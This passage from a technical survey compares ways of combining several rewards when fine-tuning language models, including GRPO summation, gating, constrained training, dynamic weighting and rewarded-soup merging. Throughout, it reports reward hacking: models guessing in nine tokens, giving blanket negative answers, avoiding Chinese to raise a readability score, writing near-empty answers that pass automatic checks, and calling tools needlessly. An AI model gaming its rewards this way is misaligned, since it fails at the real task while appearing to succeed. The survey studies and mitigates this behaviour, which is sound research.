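| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
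| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Training the 4B model on the plain sum of rewards, including the brevity reward, shortened its responses to an average of nine tokens, just enough for an answer template and a guess. Training on correctness alone gave an average of 310 tokens. The guessing model still beat the untrained one, which scored 0.076, but that is a weak baseline because the untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens and many presumably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

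Programming gave a similar result. Adding a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds to the main reward reduced the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459. The damage was smaller in some other cases. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on correctness and brevity reached 0.579 accuracy on single responses, compared with 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. Llama-3.1-8B also kept much of its accuracy under the plain sum, because it learned to reason within the length limit instead of guessing.

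These runs left out the usual KL penalty. Adding one with β = 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and β = 1 prevented nearly all learning. The paper reports no values in between, so an intermediate penalty might do better.

### Why a small weight can fail

Giving the easy reward a smaller weight does not reliably stop it from taking over. In the negative-answer setting, weights of 0.9 for the main reward and 0.1 for the easy one worked for the 4B model but failed completely for the 1.7B model. In the brevity setting, they failed for both. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the easy reward on the 1.7B model in the negative-answer setting. A smaller weight delayed the takeover, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers.

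This happens because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. Suppose the model writes eight wrong responses to a hard problem, and two of them are brief. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the two brief responses earn 0.1 and the other six earn 0. The group's mean is 0.025 and its standard deviation is 0.043, so each brief response has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. With an auxiliary weight of 0.001, the rewards, mean and standard deviation are all a hundred times smaller, so the advantages are the same. The weight has an effect only in groups where at least one response is correct.

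Such groups can be rare early in training. About 5% of the untrained 4B model's responses were correct. If all problems were equally hard, two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct response, and the share would be higher if difficulty varied.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before the shortcut displaces the main goal. The table assumes that no response can earn both rewards (η = 0). An entry of 1 means that any auxiliary weight smaller than the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that even a thousandth of the primary weight is too much.

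| Primary success rate ρ | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly with serious attempts | GRPO, starting mostly with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Standardization makes a small weight safer on easy problems but riskier on hard ones. Real training sets contain both, so a weight that looks safe on average can fail on the hardest problems. This may also explain why the 4B model did not fail with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If it learned to solve problems sooner than the smaller model, fewer of its groups would have lacked a correct response.

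A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small. It failed in all four Qwen3 maths tests, but those runs used equal weights, so they don't show whether a small weight would have helped. Dropping the division can also cause other problems. When Liu and colleagues used this variant to train a model to use software tools, none of the trained model's output had the required format.

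### Putting the rewards on the same scale

Per-objective normalization standardizes each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}_i}{\mathrm{sd}_i}$$

Here *r*<sub>ij</sub> is response *j*'s score on reward *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's scores on reward *i*. MO-GRPO uses this formula with equal weights. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, allows unequal weights and then standardizes the totals again over the whole training batch.

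*MO-GRPO* proves that under plain GRPO, with independent rewards and large groups, a reward's correlation with the final advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training. Normalizing each reward corrects this difference in scale and makes both correlations 0.71.

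Normalizing each reward separately also preserves distinctions that summing them first loses. For example, with two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1, if one response earns neither reward, GRPO computes the same advantages whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO's advantages are twice as large when the other earns both.

In translation experiments, plain GRPO trained a Llama model on a combination of accuracy and readability scores. When translating from English to Chinese, the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. The share of non-Chinese output rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. An AI judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for GRPO's. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese output raised GRPO's win rate to 71.5%, nearly matching MO-GRPO without the penalty,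 and raised MO-GRPO's to 74.0%. MO-GRPO's normalization helped most when the readability reward had an obvious loophole.

GDPO's results are also positive, though some of its gains are over GRPO training that lowered accuracy. On tool use, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five runs to 32.8%, against 30.2% for GRPO. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, a DeepSeek-R1 model of about the same size scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss of accuracy. GDPO also cut the share of responses over 4,000 tokens from 91.5% to 6.5%.

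Yet MO-GRPO scored only 0.217 in the 4B brevity test, about the same as the plain sum. Normalization gives each reward equal influence on the update, even though some are easier to earn. The theorem of Li and colleagues doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantage depends on which reward a response earned, not only on the total. Their calculations for ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight suggest that the shortcut takes over when η is below about 0.18. Above that, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

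This may explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. Liu and colleagues set a generous limit of 4,000 tokens. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model kept 74% of its responses to MATH, another set of maths problems, within this limit, so a response could easily earn both rewards. Earning both is much harder with a limit of 200 tokens. Even with the 4,000-token limit, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

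### Changing the weights during training

Dynamic reward weighting is meant to focus training on objectives that still have room to improve. Lu and colleagues propose two versions. The simpler one keeps the developer's weights and multiplies all rewards by a common factor, which grows when a new checkpoint extends the Pareto front found so far. GRPO's standardization should cancel this factor, just as it cancels a small weight when the rewards in a group take only two values, so it is hard to attribute the gains reported with GRPO to the factor. Results also improved with REINFORCE, an older algorithm. With weights that favoured accuracy, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 and responses became slightly shorter.

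The other version changes the weights themselves. After each batch it computes, for every objective *i*, the gradient ∇*J*<sub>i</sub>, which is the direction of parameter change that would improve that objective fastest. It then updates

$$w_i \;\propto\; w_i \exp\big(c\, I_i\big), \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

where *c* sets the speed of adjustment. An objective gains weight relative to the others if learning it would also help them, or if its own gradient is still large. In training Qwen3-8B for correctness, conciseness and clarity, the weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to correctness. With GRPO, average accuracy over the best checkpoints was 0.836, the same as with fixed weights that favoured accuracy, but the average response length fell from 831 to 650 tokens.

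Here the adjustment moved effort away from the easy reward, as a developer would want, but the rule does not guarantee this. An easy reward can have a large gradient early in training, when the model is most likely to adopt a shortcut. The weights also don't depend on the user's preferences, so they reflect what is useful to learn next rather than what matters most. Lu and colleagues found only limited gains on two other models, for which shorter responses meant lower accuracy. The plain sum is also most dangerous in that situation, and Li and colleagues did not test dynamic weighting there.

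### Setting limits instead of weights

Constrained training replaces a fixed weight with a target. In the common form that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, the policy maximizes one primary objective while keeping the others above minimum levels. The usual method solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; V_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i\big(V_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)$$

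where *V*<sub>0</sub> is the expected value of the main reward, *V*<sub>i</sub> that of another reward, and θ<sub>i</sub> its minimum. The Lagrange multiplier μ<sub>i</sub> acts as a weight that adjusts itself: it rises while *V*<sub>i</sub> is below its minimum and falls once *V*<sub>i</sub> is above it.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use constraints to stop the policy from pursuing any one reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue conversations, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They used an average of other text-quality measures as the true reward. They first trained on each reward alone to find its "proxy point", the score beyond which the true reward began to fall. When they combined the rewards, the best pair of scores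 differed from the two separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained the policy to stay close to the original model while each reward reached its proxy point. If the constraint is an equality, the multiplier can become negative and push an excessive score back down. They report better evaluation scores than with fixed weights. The method needs some access to the true reward to find the proxy points, although they propose a way to search for these points within a single run.

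Li and colleagues tested a different constraint, which required the policy to earn the auxiliary reward on at least half its responses and otherwise maximize correctness. Once the policy exceeded that level, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B model still ended with nine-token guesses, probably because it no longer wrote enough long solutions to learn from. In the brevity setting, the same rule left both Llama models with an accuracy above 0.6. Li and colleagues didn't test a minimum level of correctness, which would protect the main goal directly, and the poor Qwen3 results provide little evidence about how well it would work. To set that minimum, a developer would need to know what level of correctness the model can reach.

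Constraints also have technical problems. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the proxy-point method and found that the function used to bound the multipliers made them adapt too slowly, so it clipped them instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the method's guarantees hold only on average. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds its limit. With GRPO, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the other rewards, because they share a standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) made the multipliers more stable by standardizing each reward before applying them.

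### Counting the easy reward only when the main goal is met

Gating gives no credit for the auxiliary reward unless the response also earns the primary one. In trust-anchored gating, the method of Li and colleagues, the combined reward is

$$f = R_{*}\,\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where *R*<sub>*</sub> is the anchor, the reward that must come first, and the sums run over the other rewards. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut's expected reward is now 0.10 and the serious attempt's is 0.505. Their second theorem is that, under the same idealized dynamics, the serious attempt takes over from any starting policy if η < 1, ρ > 0 and λ > 0.

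In the 4B brevity test, gating scored 0.581, and responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. With gating, 33% of responses were both correct and brief, compared with 21% for the plain sum and 12% for correctness alone. On the programming task with the speed reward, gating matched correctness-only training (0.595 against 0.593) and produced slightly faster programs.

The partial credit for long correct answers matters. A rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and brief also gave nothing to brief wrong answers, yet it scored 0.219. Under that rule, a long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, so the model still learns to be brief even when that makes its answers wrong.

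Liu and colleagues had already used this kind of gate, giving the length reward only for correct answers and adding it to the correctness reward. For a single auxiliary reward, this sum is twice the gating formula with λ = 1, and GRPO's standardization removes the factor of two. On AIME, the gate raised their 7B model's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. But it also made more responses exceed the length limit, raising the share from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. The newer paper adds the proof and a procedure for choosing the anchor.

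Gating can still reduce performance on the main goal. The theorem assumes that a serious attempt earns both rewards as often as the shortcut does, which is doubtful when careful reasoning takes space. Suppose long answers are correct 90% of the time and brief ones 50%. With λ = 1, a long answer has an expected reward of 0.45 and a brief one 0.50, so training favours the less accurate style. A smaller λ would reverse this, although accuracy showed no clear trend when Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model. This preference for brief answers may explain why gating lowered the Qwen3 models' pass@4 by three to five percentage points in the brevity test. The loss was larger for Llama, where single-response accuracy was 0.766 for both models after correctness-only training but 0.657 and 0.627 with gating.

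To choose the anchor, the method trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measures each copy's per-token KL divergence from the original model. The reward whose copy diverges least becomes the anchor. The idea is that a shortcut is usually something the original model almost never does, so a reward that encourages one will move the policy further. In the 4B brevity test, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The procedure picked correctness in every setting, which a developer would have known to do without it.

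The method could choose the wrong anchor in harder cases. In the three-action model, it picks the reward whose preferred behaviour is already more common, so it would choose wrongly if the original model often took the shortcut. It could also choose a reward that nearly every response already earns, because such a reward would barely move the policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

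The paper also states that the method needs a single primary goal, that all the auxiliary rewards in its experiments were synthetic, and that its theorems cover only two rewards with values of 0 or 1. Correctness in mathematics suits these conditions. A chat assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to rank, and if a learned reward model provided the primary reward, its errors would determine when the other reward counts. Where no single goal should come first, a developer could train a separate policy on each reward and merge the policies, which avoids summing the rewards during training.

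## Merging policies trained on different rewards

A developer who trains one policy on a sum of rewards must fix the trade-off before seeing its effects, and a reward that is easy to increase can dominate the sum. In rewarded soups, Rame and colleagues train a separate policy on each reward, so the developer can choose the trade-off afterwards.

### Train first, choose the trade-off later

The developer starts from a model that has finished pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, makes one copy for each of the *N* rewards, and trains each copy on its own reward with reinforcement learning. This produces *N* specialist models with parameters θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>N</sub>. The runs are independent, so they can take place on different machines or months apart.

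To select a policy for a user, the developer next draws many sets of merging coefficients λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>N</sub>, builds the merged policy for each set, runs it on validation prompts, and scores its answers with the user's own reward, R̂. The user then gets the policy with the highest average score.

For three rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, merging replaces 66 training runs with three training runs and 66 rounds of validation. Validation also takes compute, and *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose which coefficients to validate. The researchers merged versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B that specialized in following instructions, mathematics and, in some tests, code. They compared choosing coefficients at random with a guided search that uses earlier results to pick the next candidate. The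 guided search gained little for a plain average of two models, but helped more with three models or when different groups of layers had their own coefficients. Trying a handful of values is therefore probably enough for two rewards.

### Two working hypotheses

The method depends on two conditions that Rame and colleagues call working hypotheses. Let *R*<sub>k</sub>(θ) be the average score on reward *k* of the policy with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is linear mode connectivity:

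$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)\qquad \text{for every reward } k \text{ and all coefficients } \lambda$$

The right-hand side is the average score of a system that picks one specialist at random for each prompt, choosing specialist *i* with probability λ<sub>i</sub>. So the hypothesis is that a merge does at least as well on every reward as this random choice does on average. On a chart of two rewards, the merges would then lie on or above the straight line between the two specialists.

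According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers usually find this property when the networks shared the early part of their training, or when someone has rearranged one network's neurons to match the other's. Rearranging can help because the order of neurons in a layer doesn't affect what a network computes. Two networks trained independently can therefore store the same skill in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated parameters. Rewarded soups rely on shared early training. Rame and colleagues saw good results with several architectures, both when fine-tuning changed all the parameters and when it changed only a small set. Doubling the length of training did no harm on the two tasks where they tried it.

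Policies that share a starting point don't always merge well. In *LEMUR* (2026), two policies for a simulated running robot began from the same initialization and learned from different rewards, but interpolating between them gave poor compromises. This is probably because the policies still had to learn how to run, whereas a language model already has most of its skills before fine-tuning and its weights change little. The training algorithm can matter too. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found smooth paths between models fine-tuned with some methods, but errors rose sharply in the second half of a path towards a model trained with direct preference optimization. That model writes longer solutions, which inflates the error measure, but the paper attributes the rise to more than length.

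The second hypothesis is Pareto optimality. For every policy θ on the Pareto front, some merge has the same scores:

$$\exists\,\lambda:\quad R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big)=R_k(\theta)\quad\text{for all } k$$

The Pareto front here contains the best policies that the same training procedure could reach from the same starting point. Nobody knows where that front lies for a real language model, so Rame and colleagues compared their merged policies with policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards. This is a reasonable test, but a merged policy could match the weighted-sum policies while both fall short of the front.

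### In what sense this reduces misspecification

Lemma 1 is the formal version of the claim that rewarded soups reduce reward misspecification. Suppose the user's reward is a weighted sum of the proxies,

$$\hat R = \sum_i \hat\mu_i R_i,\qquad \hat\mu_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \hat\mu_i = 1$$

If the second hypothesis holds, some merge is optimal for R̂.

To prove this, let θ be a policy that maximizes R̂, and suppose it isn't on the front. Then another policy θ′ does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. If any reward it improves has a positive weight, θ′ has a higher R̂ than θ, which contradicts the choice of θ. If all of them have zero weight, θ′ also maximizes R̂, so we can replace θ with θ′ and repeat the step until we reach a policy on the front. So at least one maximizer of R̂ lies on the front. By the second hypothesis, some merge has the same score as this maximizer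 on every reward, and therefore the same R̂.

The proof is short because the hypothesis assumes nearly everything the conclusion needs. The lemma lets the developer train the specialists without knowing the user's preference weights and correct a bad guess later by changing λ. Differences in scale between the rewards also matter less. Multiplying every helpfulness score by four doesn't change which policy is most helpful, although with a fixed KL penalty it lets the helpfulness specialist move further from the reference policy.

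Lemma 1 is useful only if the proxy rewards measure what they are meant to measure. If the harmlessness reward model gives higher scores to responses with more warnings, R̂ increases with extra warnings too, so the lemma still holds but the user gets an assistant that warns too much. If no reward measures an objective, no specialist is trained for it. The lemma also doesn't apply to a user whose reward isn't a weighted sum of the proxies.

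The choice of λ also depends on who supplies R̂ at selection time. The lemma shows that a good λ exists, but finding it requires either the user's weights or the user's judgment of sample answers. People seldom know their weights, so asking them to compare answers from a few merges seems more practical. If the developer scores the merges with another reward model, that model's errors affect the choice. This risk is smaller than in training because the search covers only dozens of candidates and can't produce new behaviour that exploits the scorer.

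### Why averaging parameters can work

Rame and colleagues can prove that interpolation is optimal in a simplified setting. In Lemma 2, each reward falls with the squared distance from its specialist, at the same rate in every direction:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2,\qquad \eta_i>0$$

A smooth reward is approximately quadratic near its maximum, though it need not fall equally fast in all directions. To find the best policy for R̂, set the gradient of the weighted sum to zero:

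$$\sum_i \hat\mu_i\eta_i(\hat\theta-\theta_i)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat\mu_i\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i \hat\mu_i\eta_i}$$

The coefficients on the right are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the best policy in the whole parameter space is a merge with λ<sub>i</sub> proportional to μ̂<sub>i</sub>η<sub>i</sub>.

For example, suppose two specialists each score 1 on their own reward and 0 on the other's, and both rewards fall at the same rate. The midpoint is half as far from each specialist as they are from each other, so it loses a quarter of a point on each reward and scores 0.75 on both. Choosing a specialist at random would average 0.5 on each. If the first reward falls four times as fast as the second, a user who weights them equally should use a coefficient of 0.8 for the first specialist and 0.2 for the second. Using the preference weights directly as merging coefficients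 is optimal only when the rates are equal. When a reward's rate of decline differs between directions, a single coefficient per specialist can't be optimal in every direction, and a further lemma bounds the resulting loss.

Lemma 4 concerns what a merged network computes. Let *f*(*x*, θ) be the network's output for input *x*, and let θ<sub>λ</sub> = (1 − λ)θ<sub>1</sub> + λθ<sub>2</sub>. The first specialist differs from the merge by θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>λ</sub> = λ(θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>), and the second by θ<sub>2</sub> − θ<sub>λ</sub> = −(1 − λ)(θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>). A first-order expansion around the merge gives

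$$f(x,\theta_1)\approx f(x,\theta_\lambda)+\lambda\,\nabla f\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

$$f(x,\theta_2)\approx f(x,\theta_\lambda)-(1-\lambda)\,\nabla f\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

Multiply the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then add them. The gradient terms cancel, which leaves

$$(1-\lambda)f(x,\theta_1)+\lambda f(x,\theta_2)=f(x,\theta_\lambda)+O\big(\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2\big)$$

Averaging the specialists' parameters approximates averaging their outputs, and halving the distance between their parameters cuts the error to about a quarter. Starting the specialists from the same model matters so much because it helps keep that distance small.

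Taking *f* to be the logarithm of a response's probability connects this result to the weighted sum. As Rafailov and colleagues showed, the optimal policy for reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with a KL penalty is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub> exp(*r*<sub>i</sub>/β). If every specialist reaches its optimum with the same β, averaging their log-probabilities gives

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\log\pi_i(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\lambda_i r_i(x,y)+\text{a term that doesn't depend on } y$$

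Once rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1, this is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards with preference weights λ. A merge of nearby specialists should therefore behave much like a policy trained on that sum. The approximation gets worse as training moves the specialists apart, and small differences in each word can add up more over a long response.

### The 2023 experiments

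Rame and colleagues first tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model already trained to follow instructions. They used PPO to train specialists to summarize news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. In every task with two rewards, the merges scored above the straight line between the specialists' scores, as the first hypothesis predicts. The merges also scored close to the policy trained on the average of both rewards.

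For the two summarization tasks, they trained policies on a range of weighted sums and compared the complete fronts by hypervolume, which they defined as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. (Other researchers often measure the area under the front, where higher is better.) On news, the soup scored 0.367 and the weighted-sum policies scored 0.340, so the standard method was modestly but clearly better. On Reddit posts, the soup was ahead, 1.176 to 1.186, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

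These tests are easier than those needed to support the general claim. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long. In the tasks other than summarization, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them, so the rewards hardly conflicted. The tests also used the same reward models for training and evaluation. The results therefore show that merging finds good trade-offs between proxy rewards, but they don't show whether people would like the answers.

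Image captioning was a better test of how merging handles many rewards. It used five standard metrics, BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, which compare a caption with human-written ones. BLEU favours precision and ROUGE favours completeness, so training on BLEU1 alone lowered ROUGE somewhat. For BLEU1 and ROUGE, the soup and the weighted-sum policies had the same hypervolume, 0.140, and using the user's preference weights as merging coefficients was close to optimal. The starting network had already trained on CIDEr, so it served as the CIDEr specialist. An equal average of all five networks beat it on every metric except CIDEr. The weighted-sum policies did better than the soup when BLEU1 was paired with METEOR, the metric least like the others.

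For image generation, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.2-billion-parameter model on two reward models of visual appeal: *ava*, trained on photograph ratings, and *cafe*, trained on a mixture of photographs and manga. The soup's front was better than that of the weighted-sum policies. Soups that gave the *cafe* specialist a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 even beat the *ava* specialist on the *ava* reward. Trading off two rewards can't explain an improvement on both, and Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also smooths out random variation between training runs.

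Not every balanced merge improved on the model it started from. One task required a network to locate the object that a phrase describes. Separate specialists were trained on small, medium and large objects. Averaging the three equally only returned performance to the starting network's level, and the policy trained on all three rewards did no better.

In the locomotion test, a simulated humanoid had to run. The reward was its speed minus a penalty for violent movement, equal to α times the sum of its squared actions. One specialist trained with α = 0 and the other with α = 1, both starting from a policy that could already run. Merging them produced reasonable compromises between risk and caution, but the standard method, training a policy directly with α = 0.5, did slightly better than any merge.

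Across these experiments the two methods usually performed similarly, so the main advantage of a soup is that it requires training fewer policies. Rame and colleagues calculated the average reward for users whose preferences between two rewards are spread evenly. Two specialists and their merges scored higher than a small set of policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards, which matched them only when the set contained many more than two policies.

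### How rewarded soups differ from model soups

The name comes from model soups, an earlier method for supervised learning. A model soup averages networks trained on the same objective with different settings, usually with equal coefficients. Averaging reduces the random errors specific to each run, such as those from the order of the training examples. But if the objective is wrong, all the networks learn the same error, and averaging doesn't remove it.

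In Rame and colleagues' captioning experiments, merging networks trained on different metrics covered the whole front, while merging two networks trained on the same metric with different random seeds covered only a small part of it. A developer can combine the two methods by first averaging several runs for each reward, which makes each specialist more reliable, and then interpolating between those averages to set the trade-off. The first step reduces variance and the second deals with unknown preference weights, but neither corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing.

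### Merging to suit individual users

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the idea to conflicting preferences. Users choose between simple and expert answers, between brief and thorough ones, and between a friendly and an unfriendly style. These choices make eight combinations but need only six specialists, one for each option, which the researchers trained from Tulu-7B with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. At inference they merge the three specialists that match the user's choices. Their strongest baseline was a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written into the prompt. The merged policy won 53% of decided comparisons when judged by GPT-4, but only 44% when judged by humans. Neither result is firm, because they tested on only 50 prompts and used the same prompts to choose training checkpoints. When they added two new styles,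 the merged policy needed only two more specialists, while the baseline had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. The merged policy then won 59% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. None of the personalized methods matched ordinary RLHF on general helpfulness, which their rewards didn't measure.

### Tests on newer and larger models

The closest replication of the original work is in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, to summarize Reddit posts, using the two original summary reward models and a third. The soup scored higher on all three rewards than a policy trained on them combined: 0.673 against 0.653 for faithfulness, 0.581 against 0.578 for summary quality, and 0.430 against 0.386 on the third. Part of the lead may come from selection, since the soup was the best of seven merges. The soup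 was slightly ahead on molecule design, and the two methods tied on DNA design.

Ghari and colleagues also tried merging during training. Every 40 steps of a 160-step run, they averaged the specialists and restarted all of them from the average, which kept them from drifting apart. This raised the three summary scores to 0.693, 0.585 and 0.440. With plain gradient updates, merging after every step is the same as training on the weighted sum of the rewards, and merging once at the end gives a rewarded soup, so their method lies between the two.

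Large developers now often train specialist models separately and then combine them. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes merging specialists in science and mathematics, code, and tool use into a model with nearly Pareto-optimal performance. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), however, says merging often gives suboptimal results. In this line of work, each reward usually applies to its own kind of prompt, so the conflict is milder than between helpfulness and harmlessness, where both rewards apply to the same answer.

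The largest direct comparison is in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* by Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), who built a model for their company's internal use. They trained specialists in dialogue, instruction following and tool calls from one fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-32B, then merged them in two steps with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of parameters instead of a straight line. They also trained single policies on all three rewards. In the table, the specialist column shows the score of the specialist trained for each benchmark. The last column shows a joint run that started from the dialogue specialist and had 1.7 times the training budget.

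| Benchmark | Shared start | Specialist | Merge | Joint run | Joint run, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company requests | 66.0 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Hard Russian dialogue | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Russian instructions | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Tool calls, English | 68.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| Tool calls, Russian | 58.2 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 65.3 |

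The merge was better than the ordinary joint run on instructions and tool calls, and slightly worse on dialogue. It kept about 90% of the specialist's gain on Russian tool calls but only 30% of the gain on instructions. The best merging order scored about four points higher on Russian tool calls than the worst. The company now uses the merged model for 116 million requests a month.

Each of the three rewards led to a different kind of reward hacking, and merging fixed none of these problems. The instruction specialist learned to write almost empty answers that passed the automatic checks, so Tsymboi and colleagues penalized answers that a separate reward model scored below a stronger model's typical answer. The tool specialist called a tool whenever it was uncertain, so they added training examples for which no tool was suitable. They also penalized length to stop the dialogue specialist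 from writing too much. Training the policies separately made these problems easier to find and fix, a practical advantage that Lemma 1 doesn't cover.

If a developer needs only one trade-off, joint training can take less computing time than merging. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint training with merging five specialists, in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The joint run averaged 61.2 over nine benchmarks and the best parameter merge averaged 61.0, but the joint run used 64% as much computing time as the five specialists together. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, found a similar saving. In their tests, merging scored 1.4 points higher than joint training on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points lower on an 8-billion-parameter model.

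The merges that did well in these two comparisons weren't strictly rewarded soups. Wu and colleagues multiplied each of the five specialists' changes to the starting model by 0.6 and added the results. The coefficients sum to 3 instead of 1, so the merged model lies outside the region that the two hypotheses and Lemma 2 describe. A true average multiplies each change by only 0.2. In *To Mix or To Merge*, that average scored 53.7, compared with 48.0 for the starting model and about 61 for the other merging rules. On one test of instruction following, it kept 11% of the specialist's gain.

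The direction of each specialist's changes to the model helps explain this. Wu and colleagues found that these directions were nearly perpendicular, and that those for instruction following and tool use had almost nothing in common with the rest. Adding such changes together causes little interference, but averaging them shrinks each one. Their merge, which used a coefficient of 0.6, kept about 60% of the gain on the harder instruction test. It beat the specialist in mathematics because training in science and code also improved mathematical reasoning. Averaging therefore does the most damage to a skill that no other specialist shares, and each reward added to an equally weighted soup weakens that skill further.

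## Where merged policies miss the best trade-off

Merging can miss the best trade-off even when both rewards are accurate and the user knows exactly how much weight to give each. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to solve by hand.

### Two losses in one example

The model in the example has only two parameters, *x* and *y*, and the rewards are

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

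Training on *r*<sub>1</sub> alone ends at (1, 1), and on *r*<sub>2</sub> alone at (3, −1). Each specialist scores the maximum of 0 on its own reward. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the best *x* is 2, halfway between the specialists, because both rewards fall at the same rate along *x*. The best *y* is −0.6, much closer to the second specialist, because the second reward falls four times as fast as the first along *y*.

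| Policy | Position | *r*<sub>1</sub> | *r*<sub>2</sub> | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| Merge, coefficients 1/2 and 1/2 | (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Merge, coefficients 2/7 and 5/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |

Using the preference weights as merging coefficients lowers this user's score by 0.9 points, mostly because the coefficient is badly chosen. A merge with coefficient λ on the second specialist lies at (1 + 2λ, 1 − 2λ) and scores −4λ² − 10(1 − λ)², which is highest at λ = 5/7. Moving from 1/2 to 5/7 recovers 0.64 points without any training. Xie and colleagues assume that a soup's coefficients equal the preference weights, but the selection step of a rewarded soup tries many coefficients on validation prompts and would land near 5/7. To that extent, the example understates how well rewarded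 soups perform.

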